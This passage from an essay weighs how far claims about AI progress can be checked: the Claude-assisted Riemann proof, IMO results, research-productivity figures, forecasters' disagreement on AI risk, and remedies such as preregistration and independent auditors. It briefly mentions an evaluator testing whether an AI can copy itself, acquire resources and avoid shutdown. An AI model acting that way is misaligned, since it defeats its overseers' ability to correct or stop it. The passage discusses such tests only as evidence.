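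The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a prize only if a qualifying outlet publishes the solution, mathematicians generally accept it, and at least two years have passed since publication, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Since Alpöge still has to write a readable version, the prize can't come before late 2028. Computers can check the proof long before people have learned from it, so the wait is not evidence against the proof.

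### What nobody outside can check

None of these checks shows how the AI found its proof. The same problem arose in 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Examiners could mark the answers, but todayheadline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* quotes the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the contest could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped.

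The question was more pressing for the Navier–Stokes result because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge on a closely related problem for almost a year, putting their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool. In a statement quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked again whether the model had trained on those sessions. If it had, the result would be weaker evidence of what the model can do unaided, and only OpenAI has the records that could settle this.

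menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the public has no procedure for repeating the discovery of the Riemann proof. A good experiment would give several mathematicians the same model and starting idea, give others an older model, and compare how far each group got. Alpöge's account describes only one success, which can't show how often such a collaboration fails.

Internal productivity figures, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's research, are even harder to check. Unlike a formal proof, which contains all the evidence for its conclusion, a productivity figure depends on private records and on someone's judgement of what counts as leading. Even if Anthropic released every message and every line of code, the records would not show how quickly the same people would have worked without Claude.

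So the best-checked evidence concerns mathematical ability, and some of the least-checked concerns the speed of AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. The evidence on mathematics has held up, but the companies haven't yet earned the same trust for their evidence on research speed.

### Whether shared evidence changes minds

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people respond to evidence about AI risk. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 22 participants were specialists concerned about AI risk and sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued, and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates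 of the risk.

The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 per cent at the start and 20 per cent at the end. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether an outside evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

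The size of the gap helps to explain this. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, while 0.12 per cent means odds of about 1 to 832. To move a consistent sceptic from 0.12 to 20 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Eight independent findings, each twice as likely in the first world, would be slightly more than enough, but a single evaluation is unlikely to be.

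The two groups also made similar short-term predictions, which means that few events before 2030 could prove either side wrong. They differed more over how the world works, for example over how quickly powerful technology changes society. Their estimates were much closer for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 40 per cent for the concerned and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

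Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, and had two people check a sample. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs, but the speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. LeCun, for example, agreed about the present state of AI with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that people cannot control superintelligence. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and the comparison can't show what the speakers would have conceded to each other in person. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, another benchmark score will do little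 by itself to settle the debate, because both sides will accept the score and disagree about what follows from it.

Both studies were mainly about catastrophe, though, and people have been readier to change their minds about timing. Surveyed researchers brought their estimated date for high-level machine intelligence forward by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, and Bengio brought his forward after ChatGPT. This may be because new results arrive every few months, which seem to change people's estimates of timing more easily than their views about catastrophe.

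### Better checks

AI companies and forecasters could register their forecasts in advance, and medical trials suggest how much this could matter. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease published before 2000 reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, only 2 of 25 did. Other things had changed too, but the fall is what one would expect if researchers had previously chosen their best result afterwards. Before collecting data, an AI company could give an outside body its definition of "leads", its rating method and its predicted figure. Forecasters could register which results would change their predicted dates, and by how much.

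For some tests, an evaluator should write new problems, show them to no company beforehand, and publish them only afterward. This is hard because a model usually runs on its maker's computers, so the company receives every question as soon as the test begins. Unless the company promises to delete the questions or lets the evaluator run the model on separate machines, each set of problems is safe to use only once.

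Outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, where they could examine training records, choose which experiments to repeat, and interview staff without a manager present. Who chooses and pays them can affect what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund, and had some of the readings checked again. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund without choosing their evaluators. The evaluators would also need the right to publish unfavourable conclusions, with redactions only for genuine secrets and security risks.

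**Financial stakes should be disclosed.** Alpöge finished his proof on 15 November, and Mint reports that he then asked Amodei whether he could announce it, because Anthropic was about to list its shares. He published the day after the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he called the timing "horrible" in his statement and said that a cynical reading of it was false. Any stake he has in the company is relevant to his description of what Claude contributed, though not to the theorem. Forecasters, evaluators and critics should also disclose any shares, grants, consultancy fees or book contracts they have.

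Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies and probably the weakest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this inflated their advice even more, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. Someone who learns that a forecaster owns Anthropic shares still has to guess how much to discount the forecast, and would do better to find a person without shares who has seen the same data.
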